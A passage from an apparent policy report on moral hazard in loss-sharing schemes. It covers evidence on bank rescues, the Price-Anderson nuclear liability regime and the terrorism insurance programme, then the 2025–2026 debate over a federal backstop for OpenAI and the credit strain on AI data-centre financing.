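The range from 38 to 89 percent includes the tipping point of 62.5 percent in the first section's example. But Dam and Koetter's model assumes that risk rises smoothly as rescue becomes more likely, so their estimates could not show a sudden change at any level. An average across thousands of different banks would also look smooth, even if each bank had its own tipping point.

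In the earlier version, Dam and Koetter also tested which supervisory actions weakened the link between expected rescue and risk. Actions aimed directly at a bank's managers did, and penalties did to a lesser extent. Warnings and restrictions on the bank's business did not, although they may have reduced risk in other ways. This suggests that removing SVB's managers was more useful against moral hazard than limiting the pay of Citigroup's.

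The main weakness is the assumption that politics affects rescues but not lending. Local politicians often sit on the boards of savings banks, so they might influence both. Dam and Koetter also had to assume that every rescued bank would otherwise have failed. The rescue money came from funds run by the banks' own associations, not from the government. Banks may behave differently when other banks are paying, because those banks have a reason to watch them.

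### American banks that received public capital

Dam and Koetter studied banks that might expect help, while researchers in the United States could examine what banks did after receiving it. Many American banks applied for capital from TARP, the fund Congress created in October 2008, and officials approved some applications and refused others. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) compared approved and refused banks before and after the decisions, using data on individual mortgages and company loans to adjust for loan demand and borrowers' creditworthiness.

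Banks that received TARP capital made riskier loans and bought riskier securities. Most of this shift took place within categories that the capital rules treated alike. For example, if the rules require $4 of capital for every $100 of mortgages, whether borrowers' incomes are five times their payments or only twice, a bank can replace safer mortgages with riskier ones, earn more interest and report the same capital ratio. The TARP money raised the ratio, so the banks looked safer to regulators while their share prices became more volatile and their risk of default increased.

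This finding matters for any remedy that relies on rules, because a bank can take more risk without breaking a limit if regulators measure risk in broad categories.

The comparison is imperfect because officials chose which banks to help, and approved and refused banks may have differed in ways that the records do not show. The study also left out some of the largest banks, according to *Risky business*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade. Officials wanted TARP to support lending during a recession, so they may have been willing to accept some of the extra risk. The study measures what banks do after they receive public capital, not what other banks do because they hope for it.

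Del Viva and colleagues studied a longer period, from 1980 to 2014, according to an Esade article. They looked at whether bank shares resembled lottery tickets, with a small chance of a very large gain, and concluded that bailouts encouraged the rescued institutions to take more risk. The longer period makes it less likely that the TARP result only reflects the unusual conditions of 2008.

### Evidence that banks in trouble become more careful

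*How Important Is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) found that distressed American banks, on average, reduced their borrowing relative to their capital and became less risky on the measures the researchers could observe. The study covered 1985 to 1994 and 2005 to 2014, two periods that included financial crises. Its findings run against the expectation that banks close to failure are the most tempted to gamble, because their shareholders have little left to lose and insured depositors have no reason to leave.

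This may be because supervisors press weak banks to raise capital and cut risky lending, managers want to keep their jobs, or shareholders still hope to save a valuable business. Banks may still have been tempted to gamble, even if other pressures usually outweighed the temptation. An average can also hide a few banks that gambled heavily, and a few large failures can account for most of the losses. Duchin and Sosyura's finding also suggests that banks can add risk in places that ordinary measures miss.

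This evidence should temper GAO's conclusion that the exception can encourage riskier lending. GAO's 2025 review covered 18 studies, including one by Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz; Padma Sharma's *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* (2022), on the savings and loan crisis; and Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung's *Rethinking moral hazard* (2024), on government protection and bank risk-taking. GAO did not report the size of the effect in any study or discuss contrary results.

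### When a firmer safety net may do less harm

John Crawford, a legal scholar, argued in *The Moral Hazard Paradox of Financial Safety Nets* (2015) that a firmer safety net can sometimes reduce the harm from moral hazard. The usual remedy is to make rescues rarer or less generous.

Suppose the bank has borrowed 60 from depositors and 30 from bondholders who rank behind them. The law guarantees neither group more than the bank's assets will fetch. Depositors may run, so officials are likely to stop a panic by rescuing both groups. If all the lenders put the probability of a rescue at 0.8, the bank gambles, as in the first section's table.

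If the government instead firmly guarantees the deposits, depositors have no reason to run, and officials can let the bondholders lose money without starting a panic. As in the first section, bondholders who expect no rescue charge the bank for its risk, so it chooses the safe asset. The more generous guarantee to depositors leads the bank to take less risk, and the government pays nothing.

The argument depends on officials letting bondholders lose money, which the Wachovia plan puts in doubt, and on banks having enough bondholders. At a bank like SVB, which relied mainly on deposits, the government would have to use supervision, capital requirements or charges that rise with risk, like those of the German savings banks' support fund.

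A firm guarantee may reduce total harm even where it encourages some extra risk, because fewer sound banks fail alongside unsound ones when there are fewer runs. None of the studies above compares the harm from the extra risk with the benefit of fewer runs, so Crawford's argument is possible but not yet supported by measurement.

### How far the evidence reaches

The studies support a moderate version of the moral hazard claim. Most studies that directly examine guarantees or rescues find that protection increases risk, and the effect is large enough to matter. Dam and Koetter's estimate amounts to nearly three more banks in distress for every hundred. But the evidence on German savings banks is mixed, distressed American banks seem on average to have become more careful, and lenders expected fewer rescues of the largest banks after 2008 than before.

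Several conditions help explain these differences. Protection is more likely to encourage risk if the bank's future business is worth little to its owners, if supervisors do little to restrain its managers, and if regulators' measures miss the risk. It is less likely to do so if part of the bank's funding comes from creditors who expect no rescue.

None of the studies isolates the systemic risk exception, because each examines a different kind of protection:

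| Evidence | Kind of protection | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|
| Gropp and colleagues | Permanent public guarantee, later withdrawn | Lenders to small savings banks |
| Dam and Koetter | Capital from bank associations' funds | Banks that stay open, and their creditors |
| Duchin and Sosyura | Capital from the Treasury | Banks that stay open, and their owners |
| Berndt and colleagues | Rescue that investors think possible | Wholesale creditors of the largest banks |
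| The exception since 2010 | Case-by-case decision after a bank has closed | Uninsured depositors |

The exception is tied more closely to depositors' behaviour than to shareholders' hopes of survival, so its effect could be weaker than TARP's, or stronger at a bank that depends on large deposits. Officials have used it too rarely for a large sample, and always alongside other emergency measures, such as the Federal Reserve's lending programme in 2023.

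A better test would compare the loans made over the following years by banks whose customers became more confident of a rescue in March 2023 with those made by similar banks whose customers did not. A suitable comparison group would be hard to find because the announcement reached every bank in the country at once. Researchers could not identify the affected banks by uninsured deposits alone, because the banks with the most uninsured deposits also faced the most pressure to become cautious after the run.

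## Nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks: two standing programmes that share losses

Officials approve bank rescues to stop runs, and the rescues protect people who chose to leave money with a bank. A reactor accident or a bombing can harm people who never dealt with the firm involved, so it is a closer parallel to an accident caused by an AI system. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers nuclear accidents, and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 covers terrorist attacks. Both laws settle in advance who will pay, and both have officials make a finding after the event.

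### Who pays after a reactor accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because companies would not build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them. The operator must answer for all harm to the public, but only up to a cap. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe how the money would be raised:

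1. Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. A pool of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers sells it, and in 2025 the average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million.
2. If the harm exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A surcharge of up to 5 percent can raise this to $165.9 million. No reactor pays more than $24.7 million a year.
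3. The industry's liability ends at about $16.3 billion. Congress then decides whether to provide more, and the act does not say where that money would come from.

Suppose an accident causes $2 billion of harm. Insurance covers $500 million, and reactor owners split the other $1.5 billion, at about $15.8 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident pays the same per reactor as a company whose plants ran perfectly. Even at the cap, the owner of the damaged reactor would pay about 1 percent of the total, spread over nearly seven years.

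Sharing losses weakens the incentive to take care. In the first section's example, a precaution costing 3 made an accident 5 percentage points less likely and saved the company 5 on average under full liability. If 95 owners share the harm equally, the precaution saves the company only 5 ÷ 95, or about 0.05, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. But a reactor accident also damages the operator's own property. If that loss is at least 59 and nobody reimburses it, the precaution is again worth its cost.

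The cap is low compared with the harm from the worst accident of recent decades. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan has caused more than $90 billion in harm to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Three reactors released radiation there. The cap for a similar accident at one American site would be $47.8 billion, because the shared charge would apply once for each reactor.

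A reactor below 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of insurance and pays no shared charge, and the federal government covers further harm up to a total of $560 million. The government also pays the whole liability of contractors that run Department of Energy nuclear sites. Because those contractors pay no damages, the law relies on penalties to make them careful. The department can fine them for safety violations, and their employees and directors can face criminal charges for knowingly and wilfully breaking safety rules.

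### The finding that the regulator declined to make

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can declare an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Injured people then no longer have to prove that the operator was negligent, the operator cannot argue that they contributed to their own injuries, and they have longer to file a claim. They must still prove that the accident harmed them and how much.

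A bank certification protects creditors from losses, while this finding exposes the operator and the other responsible parties to more claims. The finding should therefore make operators slightly more careful, although insurance and the shared charge would absorb most of the extra cost.

The accident must pass two tests, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* sets out:

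- **Radiation.** Someone outside the plant received, or could have received, a dose above a set level, such as 20 rem to the whole body or 30 rem to the thyroid. (An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.) Contamination of nearby property above set levels also counts.
- **Harm.** The accident killed or put in hospital at least five people within 30 days, or caused at least $5 million of damage in total or $2.5 million to one person. It also qualifies if at least 50 people each lost $5,000 or more and the total reached $1 million. These amounts date from 1968.

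The most serious accident at an American commercial reactor began on March 28, 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. The governor advised nearby pregnant women and families with young children to leave. The NRC began considering whether to make a finding that July and declined to make one in April 1980. It explained its decision in *In the Matter of Whether the Accident at the Three Mile Island Nuclear Station* (1980).

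The radiation test decided the matter. NRC staff deliberately made high estimates by imagining a person who always moved to wherever exposure was greatest. Even this person's dose was generally 4 to 25 times below the thresholds. The NRC thought the highest dose any real person received was probably about 0.075 rem. Lawyers for local residents proposed a more extreme case, a child who stayed at the site boundary and downwind of the plant throughout the 43 days of iodine releases. The NRC rejected this as unrealistic.

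Because an accident must pass both tests, the NRC made no finding on harm. It admitted that the harm test would have been hard to apply. The people who wrote the criteria had expected serious damage to come from large releases of radiation, but most of the claims from Three Mile Island were for evacuation, lost business, lower property values and mental suffering. The NRC noted that a worse accident could force a wide evacuation and still release little radiation.

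This bears on whether officials should publish criteria for rescues before a crisis, a question on which Barofsky and Geithner disagreed. Because the NRC had clear criteria, it could apply them openly, with a public hearing, and refuse to certify the accident despite pressure from residents. But the criteria did not fit the first serious accident, which is the problem Geithner expected with any fixed rule.

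Public Citizen, a consumer group, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in July 1979 to change the criteria. The NRC said in 1980 that it was re-examining them, and one commissioner thought they rested on an outdated view of acceptable radiation doses. In 2000 NRC staff recommended denying the petition and withdrawing the planned amendments. Public Citizen criticised the denial in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary*.

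The refusal left claimants to prove their cases under ordinary law, and the last litigation ended in 2003. But insurers did not wait for the finding before advancing living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursing more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of insurance then available, so other operators paid nothing. No accident has triggered the shared charge.

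### How large is the subsidy?

The cap saves operators the cost of insuring against harm above it. Some defenders of the act have argued that this is not a subsidy because no accident has ever exceeded the limit. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in the magazine Regulation (2002) that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would help him whether or not he crashed.

Economists have tried to estimate the value of the cap in two ways. One is to extrapolate from what insurers charge for existing cover to what they would charge for much more. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell did this in *Subsidy To Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit* (1990) and estimated the value at up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. In 1998, Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes cut the estimates by a factor of about ten by correcting an error in how Dubin and Rothwell had interpreted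 the insurance arrangements.

The other way to estimate the subsidy is to multiply the chance of a catastrophic accident by the harm it would cause. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used government studies of two plants to reach about $600,000 per reactor per year. It described an accident that would cause $500 billion of damage and happen three times in 100 million years. That comes to only $15,000 a year, so the $600,000 must include either an error or something the office did not explain. The office warned against treating its figure as precise, but said that even a subsidy ten times as large would raise the cost of electricity from a new plant by only about 1 percent.

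| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | Up to $33 million | Projection from existing premiums |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | About a tenth of that | Same method, corrected |
| Congressional Budget Office | $600,000 | Chance of an accident times its harm |

Grist also quoted a federal estimate of about $30 million, in 1991 dollars.

Heyes trusted neither his own figure nor Dubin and Rothwell's. Both rely on the assumption that insurers know the true odds of a catastrophe and charge accordingly, but he thought nobody knew those odds. The budget office's method avoids that assumption but depends on engineers' estimates of events that have never happened at an American plant. The highest figure is more than 50 times the lowest, so we cannot tell from these estimates whether the effect on safety is large or small. Heyes thought the cap must weaken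 the incentive to prevent a catastrophe, but he knew of little or no hard evidence on how operators had responded. He also noted that an accident would cost the operator enormous sums even with the cap.

The comparison with full liability can also mislead, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Liability beyond the value of its assets does not deter such a firm. An electricity company facing $500 billion of claims would go bankrupt before paying them in full, even if the law did not cap its liability. The act's defenders can therefore argue that victims get more with it than without it, because it guarantees them $16.3 billion instead of leaving them to claim against one bankrupt company.

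### What operators did after Three Mile Island

The accident cost the plant's owners far more than it cost the insurers who paid the public's claims. Cleaning up the reactor took more than a decade and cost about $1 billion, but the owners had only about $300 million of property insurance. They also had to buy replacement electricity and came close to bankruptcy.

The rest of the industry responded quickly. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect and grade each plant. In 1980 they founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. At first it covered the cost of replacement power after an accident. Some utilities had shared property risks through an earlier mutual since 1973, but the industry had no joint inspection body before INPO.

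Operators had little reason to create one sooner. Many people in the industry had treated a plant that met the regulator's rules as safe enough. The presidential commission on the accident criticised this attitude and urged the industry to set and police its own standards. Utilities also learned from the accident that a mistake at one plant could hurt all of them, because the NRC stopped issuing new operating licences for a time and public opposition grew.

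The shared liability charge, of up to $5 million per reactor, already existed in 1979. It gave every operator a stake in the safety of the others, but it had not led them to inspect one another. Managers can easily ignore a charge that comes only after a rare accident, because it does not appear in this year's budget. An insurance premium is due every year, and the insurer can raise it or refuse cover after a bad inspection. NEIL has used INPO's grades in setting its premiums.

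The NRC strengthened this pressure after the accident by requiring operators to carry property insurance for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged site. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. Only NEIL currently provides this insurance, so an operator that lost NEIL's cover would struggle to meet a condition of its licence.

This history supports charging before a loss, especially when inspections affect the price. It doesn't prove that the insurer made plants safer. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over the next two decades, but the NRC also tightened its rules in that period, and owners who had watched another company nearly fail had their own reasons to improve.

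Insurance also creates moral hazard. Trout (2025) argued in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that cover reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages. An insurer can charge by risk, share losses with its customers, inspect them and refuse the bad ones. The nuclear mutual has an advantage over ordinary insurers because its owners know the technology and pay for one another's mistakes. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, has suggested a similar mutual for AI developers.

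### How the terrorism programme shares losses

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial property policies without a separate charge. Afterwards many refused to cover it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that the withdrawal froze construction and grounded aviation. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, who may decline it. The Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses from a large attack.

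The law sets these steps:

1. The Treasury Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, then decides whether to certify the event as an act of terrorism. It must be a violent or dangerous act intended to coerce the public or influence the government, and it must normally have caused damage in the United States. The Secretary may not certify it unless insured property and casualty losses exceed $5 million. Courts cannot review the decision.
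2. The Treasury pays nothing unless insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a calendar year.
3. Each insurer pays its own losses up to a deductible, set at 20 percent of the premiums it earned the previous year on the types of insurance the programme covers.
4. Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20 percent. The obligation to pay stops when total insured losses reach $100 billion in a year.
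5. The Treasury recovers some or all of its money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies.

Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in covered premiums last year and faces $700 million of claims from a certified attack. Its deductible is $200 million. The Treasury pays 80 percent of the remaining $500 million, or $400 million, and the insurer pays $300 million in all.

The recovery depends on how much insurers as a whole have paid. Each year the Treasury calculates a threshold, in the tens of billions of dollars, from the industry's average total deductibles. If an attack caused $10 billion of insured losses and the Treasury paid $4 billion of that, the insurers' $6 billion would be far below the threshold. The Treasury would then have to collect 140 percent of its payments, or $5.6 billion, from policyholders. After a much larger attack, the insurers' own losses could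 exceed the threshold. Recovery would then be optional, and taxpayers might bear the cost.

The surcharge rises with a customer's premium but not with the customer's risk of attack. A warehouse owner in Nebraska could help pay for the losses from a bombing in Manhattan, even if the warehouse had no terrorism cover. Insurers can charge the Manhattan building more in advance, and the large deductible gives them reason to avoid insuring too many buildings close together. But the Treasury charges insurers nothing for its 80 percent share, so they have less reason to insist on better security or to limit their exposure to a very large attack.

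### Boston and the question of certification

No Treasury Secretary is publicly known to have certified an attack under the act. The programme has never paid a claim, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Congressman Flood's office, 2026).

The Boston Marathon bombing of April 15, 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called it an act of terror, but the Treasury did not certify it. Insured losses under the covered types of policy appear to have been below the $5 million required for certification, since much of the cost was medical care paid by health insurance, which the programme does not cover. If so, the Treasury Secretary had no power to certify the bombing.

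Certification matters to private contracts even when the Treasury would pay nothing. Some policies cover only certified attacks and others exclude them, so a business's claim can depend on whether the attack is certified. The original law set no deadline for that decision, so after the bombing, businesses near the finish line had no firm date by which they would know. An official who expects certification to trigger private payments, public spending or political criticism may prefer to delay. In 2015 Congress told the Treasury to study a timetable for these decisions and write rules about it.

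The low number of certifications makes the programme's moral hazard hard to judge. Insurers have collected premiums with federal protection for more than two decades, but nobody has seen how officials would behave after a large attack. By contrast, officials used the bank exception several times within a few months in 2008 and 2009.

### The renewal under way in 2026

Congress created the terrorism programme as a temporary measure but renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and it now expires on December 31, 2027. In January 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 51 to 2 to extend it for another seven years, with small changes to the certification process (National Association of Realtors, *House Committee Advances Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) Reauthorization*, 2026). The full House passed the bill 373 to 15 on June 29. The bill would raise the minimum loss for certification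 from $5 million to $10 million from 2029 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026).

In July the Senate had not yet acted on the bill, and a bipartisan group of senators had introduced its own seven-year extension. The current programme remains in force through 2027 even if the Senate does not act by the end of 2026.

The Price-Anderson Act has a much longer horizon. In 2024 Congress extended by 40 years, to the end of 2065, the power to cover newly licensed reactors. Congress has used the terrorism programme's more frequent renewals to make insurers bear more of the cost of attacks, but each deadline also creates pressure to renew before cover disappears.

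### Who pays, and whether the price reflects the risk

| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorist attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | Insurance bought by the operator, $500 million per site | Insurers' deductibles |
| Next payment | Equal charge on all large reactors, after the accident | Treasury pays 80 percent, insurers 20 percent |
| Repayment to government | None needed, unless Congress adds money or the reactor is small | Surcharge on commercial policyholders, after the attack |
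| Limit | About $16.3 billion per accident at one large reactor | $100 billion a year |
| Part paid for in advance | The first $500 million | The insurers' share, through premiums |
| Part with no advance price | The shared charge and all harm above the cap | The Treasury's share and all losses above the limit |

Critics object that neither programme charges for the risk the public bears. Nuclear operators pay nothing for the liability cap, and insurers pay nothing for the Treasury's promise. Like the special assessment on banks, the equal charge on reactors and the surcharge on policyholders give no discount for being careful. People who expect government aid may also buy too little insurance, a form of moral hazard that economists call charity hazard. A business can decline terrorism cover and hope that Congress will help it after an attack, as it helped the airlines in 2001.

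Supporters reply that private insurers would otherwise withdraw. Terrorism is hard to insure because attackers choose their targets and one attack can damage hundreds of buildings. *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office, cites the programme's brief lapse from December 2014, when exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically and terrorism cover became effectively unavailable. The lapse is good evidence that cover can disappear overnight, but weaker evidence about the long run, because Congress restored the programme within two weeks and insurers had no time to develop products without federal help.

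The nuclear industry says much the same about new reactors. Heyes accepted that nobody might invest without the act, but did not think this was enough to justify the subsidy. He thought someone still had to show that the plants are worth having and that the market undervalues them. He also argued that the act's original purpose of helping a new industry was hard to invoke after 45 years.

Even if private insurers would withdraw, the government could charge operators or insurers an annual premium for protection against losses above their own cover. The disagreement over the nuclear subsidy shows how hard it would be to set the right amount. But a premium can encourage care even if its average level is wrong, as long as badly run plants pay more than well-run ones. Inspectors can often tell which plants are worse without knowing the exact odds of a meltdown.

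## OpenAI and the question of a government backstop

Laws set out how much of a loss the government will share with nuclear operators and terrorism insurers, but no such law covers companies that build AI. In November 2025, a remark by OpenAI's chief financial officer started a public argument over whether the government would still rescue an AI company that ran out of money.

That argument was about financial failure, in which a company cannot pay its debts, rather than safety failure, in which an AI system harms people. An AI company can go bankrupt without its systems hurting anyone, and a company with dangerous systems can be very profitable. Executives and critics have often discussed the two kinds of failure together, which makes it harder to tell what anyone has asked for or promised.

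### Three days in November 2025

On Wednesday, November 5, Sarah Friar told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its data centres. She mentioned a "backstop", a guarantee that would make loans cheaper and let the borrower take on more debt for each dollar of its own money. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, wrote in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* (2025) that many people heard this as a request for the kind of help banks had received. Friar soon said that she had worded the remark badly and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop.

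Her account of what a guarantee does was accurate, and it explains why people were alarmed. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion. Without a guarantee, lenders provide $7 billion and the owners $3 billion. If the data centre ends up worth only $6 billion, the owners lose their $3 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. With a federal guarantee, lenders might provide $8.5 billion and the owners $1.5 billion. If the data centre again ends up worth $6 billion, the owners lose only $1.5 billion, and the public pays the lenders the $2.5 billion they are still owed.

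Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in response on Thursday, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions.

Altman also had to explain a comment from a few weeks earlier, when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about insurance for AI risks, with nuclear power as the comparison. Altman had said he thought "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort", though he did not expect it to write policies as it does for nuclear plants. In Thursday's post he said he had meant catastrophes, such as someone using AI to launch a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and not a company that had built too many data centres. That explanation fits Cowen's question. So Altman had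 been talking about safety failure, while Friar had been talking about financial failure, but their remarks reached the public in the same week and sounded like one plan.

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on Thursday that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and added, "If one fails, others will take its place." On Friday, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans for a backstop (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

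The commitment problem applies to these denials, because officials can easily refuse a rescue that nobody needs yet. But the denials may have had some effect. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued that OpenAI gained more from the impression that it could not fail than it would from a bailout. The impression reassured lenders and foreign governments weighing large deals, and it made politicians wary of withdrawing support for AI. It worked best while nobody spoke about it. Once Friar had mentioned a backstop, officials had to refuse it in public, and investors heard them.

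### What OpenAI had already asked for

OpenAI had written to the White House in October 2025 to propose several kinds of federal support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, one request was for federal grants, cost-sharing, loans or loan guarantees to strengthen the country's industrial base. The article contrasts the letter with Altman's statement that the market, not the government, would deal with the consequences if OpenAI's bets were wrong.

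The two positions are compatible if read narrowly. Altman ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centres, and the letter sought help for the factories that supply the industry. Altman said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. Leicht thought critics were unfair to treat such requests as bailout plans, because the United States has an interest in making chips at home whichever developer succeeds.

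A guarantee for suppliers would still move some of OpenAI's risk to the public. A chip factory that depends on orders from AI companies will struggle to repay its loans if those orders disappear. Its lenders would normally check how reliable the customers are, and charge more or demand a larger down payment if they had doubts, but a guarantee would let them stop checking. The guarantee wouldn't cover OpenAI's own lenders, but the company could order chips with less regard to whether it could pay for them.

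### Talks on a public stake

The Decoder reported that by June 2026 OpenAI and the Trump administration had been discussing a government stake in the company for more than a year. OpenAI might hand over shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pay American citizens directly. The two sides had not set terms. Private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, and the company was preparing to go public.

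Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill that would go much further. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the shares of the largest AI companies, give the government votes and board seats, and pass the returns to citizens. The administration already held stakes in Intel, IBM and other technology companies. In November 2026, Trump pressed the board of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. Trump then also raised the idea of a government stake in the company. Daniel Horowitz, a host at the conservative outlet Blaze Media, described the episode that month in a column against bailouts.

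The Decoder raised the worry that a government with shares in a company has a direct reason to rescue it. Suppose a rescue would cost 20 and the company's failure would cost the economy 15. A government without shares would not pay for the rescue. If it held shares worth 10 that only a rescue could save, the rescue's benefit would rise to 25 and the government would pay.

Shares can also compensate the public. Citigroup paid for its 2008 guarantee in preferred stock, but only once it was in trouble. If AI companies handed over shares while they were healthy, the public would collect something like an insurance premium in advance, and would gain if the companies did well. But the premium would not rise when a company borrowed more or took bigger risks. Board seats might let the government restrain that behavior, though a government that wanted dividends for its citizens might prefer not to.

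### Linked financing and the credit strain of 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published figures in October 2026 that help explain why one failure could spread. According to Horowitz, the IMF counted 14 disclosed deals since 2023 that involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, tied to $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Horowitz was arguing against rescues, but the figures do not depend on his argument.

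In deals of this kind, a supplier invests in its own customer. Suppose a chip maker puts $3 billion into a cloud company. The investment helps the cloud company borrow another $6.5 billion, and the cloud company spends all $9.5 billion on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $9.5 billion of sales, although only $6.5 billion came from outside. Higher sales support its share price, which makes the next investment easier. The arrangement works if the cloud company eventually earns enough from its own customers. If it does not, the chip maker loses both sales and the value of its investment.

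By the IMF's figures, the promised revenue exceeds the equity and debt by about $450 billion. Customers would have to fund the difference from earnings or more borrowing. Horowitz also cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return.

Nvidia has itself become a large guarantor, with up to $118 billion of guarantees listed in its latest accounts, according to Horowitz. It earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, and at that rate less than two quarters of profit would cover the full amount. But customers would most likely call on the guarantees when demand for AI had fallen and Nvidia's own profits were falling too.

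Lenders grew nervous in the autumn. DiMauro (2026) reported in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* on October 15 that investors were buying credit default swaps on Oracle and on CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out AI computing power. These contracts pay the buyer if a borrower fails to repay, so their price rises when investors fear default. KSL reported in *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* that prices for insuring American technology debt had reached a record, with the greatest stress at data centres that depend on future revenue.

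By November 25 the strain had worsened. A CoreWeave bond due in 2031 traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, yielding 17.9 percent, according to the German market report *KI-Schulden* (2026). CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September and had paid $846 million in interest over the previous three months. HSBC sold about $300 million of debt from an $18 billion data centre project in New Mexico for roughly 85 cents on the dollar, Horowitz reported. Oracle had sent a notice on the same project invoking events outside its control, amid doubts about the construction and power timetable.

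### Overt and covert bailouts

Governments can help a struggling industry without paying its debts. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the law professor Cheryl Block divided bailouts into overt and covert ones. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, by Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, applied her distinction to AI in November 2026. An overt bailout gives distressed businesses cash or credit guarantees. A covert one props them up through looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competition, which hide its purpose and beneficiaries. The Treasury tax notice that preceded Wells Fargo's bid for Wachovia in 2008 is a plausible example of a covert bailout.

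Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer mainly criticise the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate approved in November and sent to the House. It would write into law many of the energy policies the AI industry wants and make data centres easier to build. It is presented as protecting household electricity customers, but it only requires utilities to obtain "reasonable financial assurances" that they can recover the cost of new power lines and generators from a data centre's owner or operator. The owner is often a shell company with few assets besides the building. If it goes bankrupt, the utility's other customers may have to pay.

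This objection has some force. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on connections for a data centre whose owner has a 10 percent chance of failing before it pays. If the owner fails, the utility recovers 40 percent. Other customers then carry an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.6 × $1 billion, or $60 million, and nobody charges the data centre for it. But regulators could read "reasonable" strictly and demand a cash deposit or a guarantee from the large company behind the project, which would remove most of the loss.

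The word "covert" can also be applied too broadly. If every policy that helps an industry counts as a hidden bailout, so does a new road to a factory. For moral hazard, it matters more whether the help becomes more valuable as the company approaches failure. A healthy company gains about as much from a quick permit as a failing one, so the permit does little to encourage excessive risk-taking. A guarantee, by contrast, is most valuable to lenders when the company is likely to fail.

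| Measure | Block's category | Worth more as a company nears failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal guarantee of data centre loans, which Friar mentioned and OpenAI then disowned | Overt | Yes |
| Loan guarantees for suppliers, which OpenAI requested | Overt, but OpenAI would benefit indirectly | Yes, if AI orders collapse |
| Power connections that a bankrupt data centre leaves unpaid | Covert | Yes |
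| Looser securities rules for some data centre debt | Covert | Partly, since weak borrowers find lenders more easily |
| Faster permits for data centres and power lines | Covert at most | Hardly |

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say that the Securities and Exchange Commission signalled in the summer of 2026 that it would in effect exempt certain data centre debt from key rules. They argue that this makes it easier to package risky debt and sell it throughout the financial system. If so, more institutions would lose money in a crash, and officials would feel more pressure to prevent one.

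### The liability recommendation of November 12, 2026

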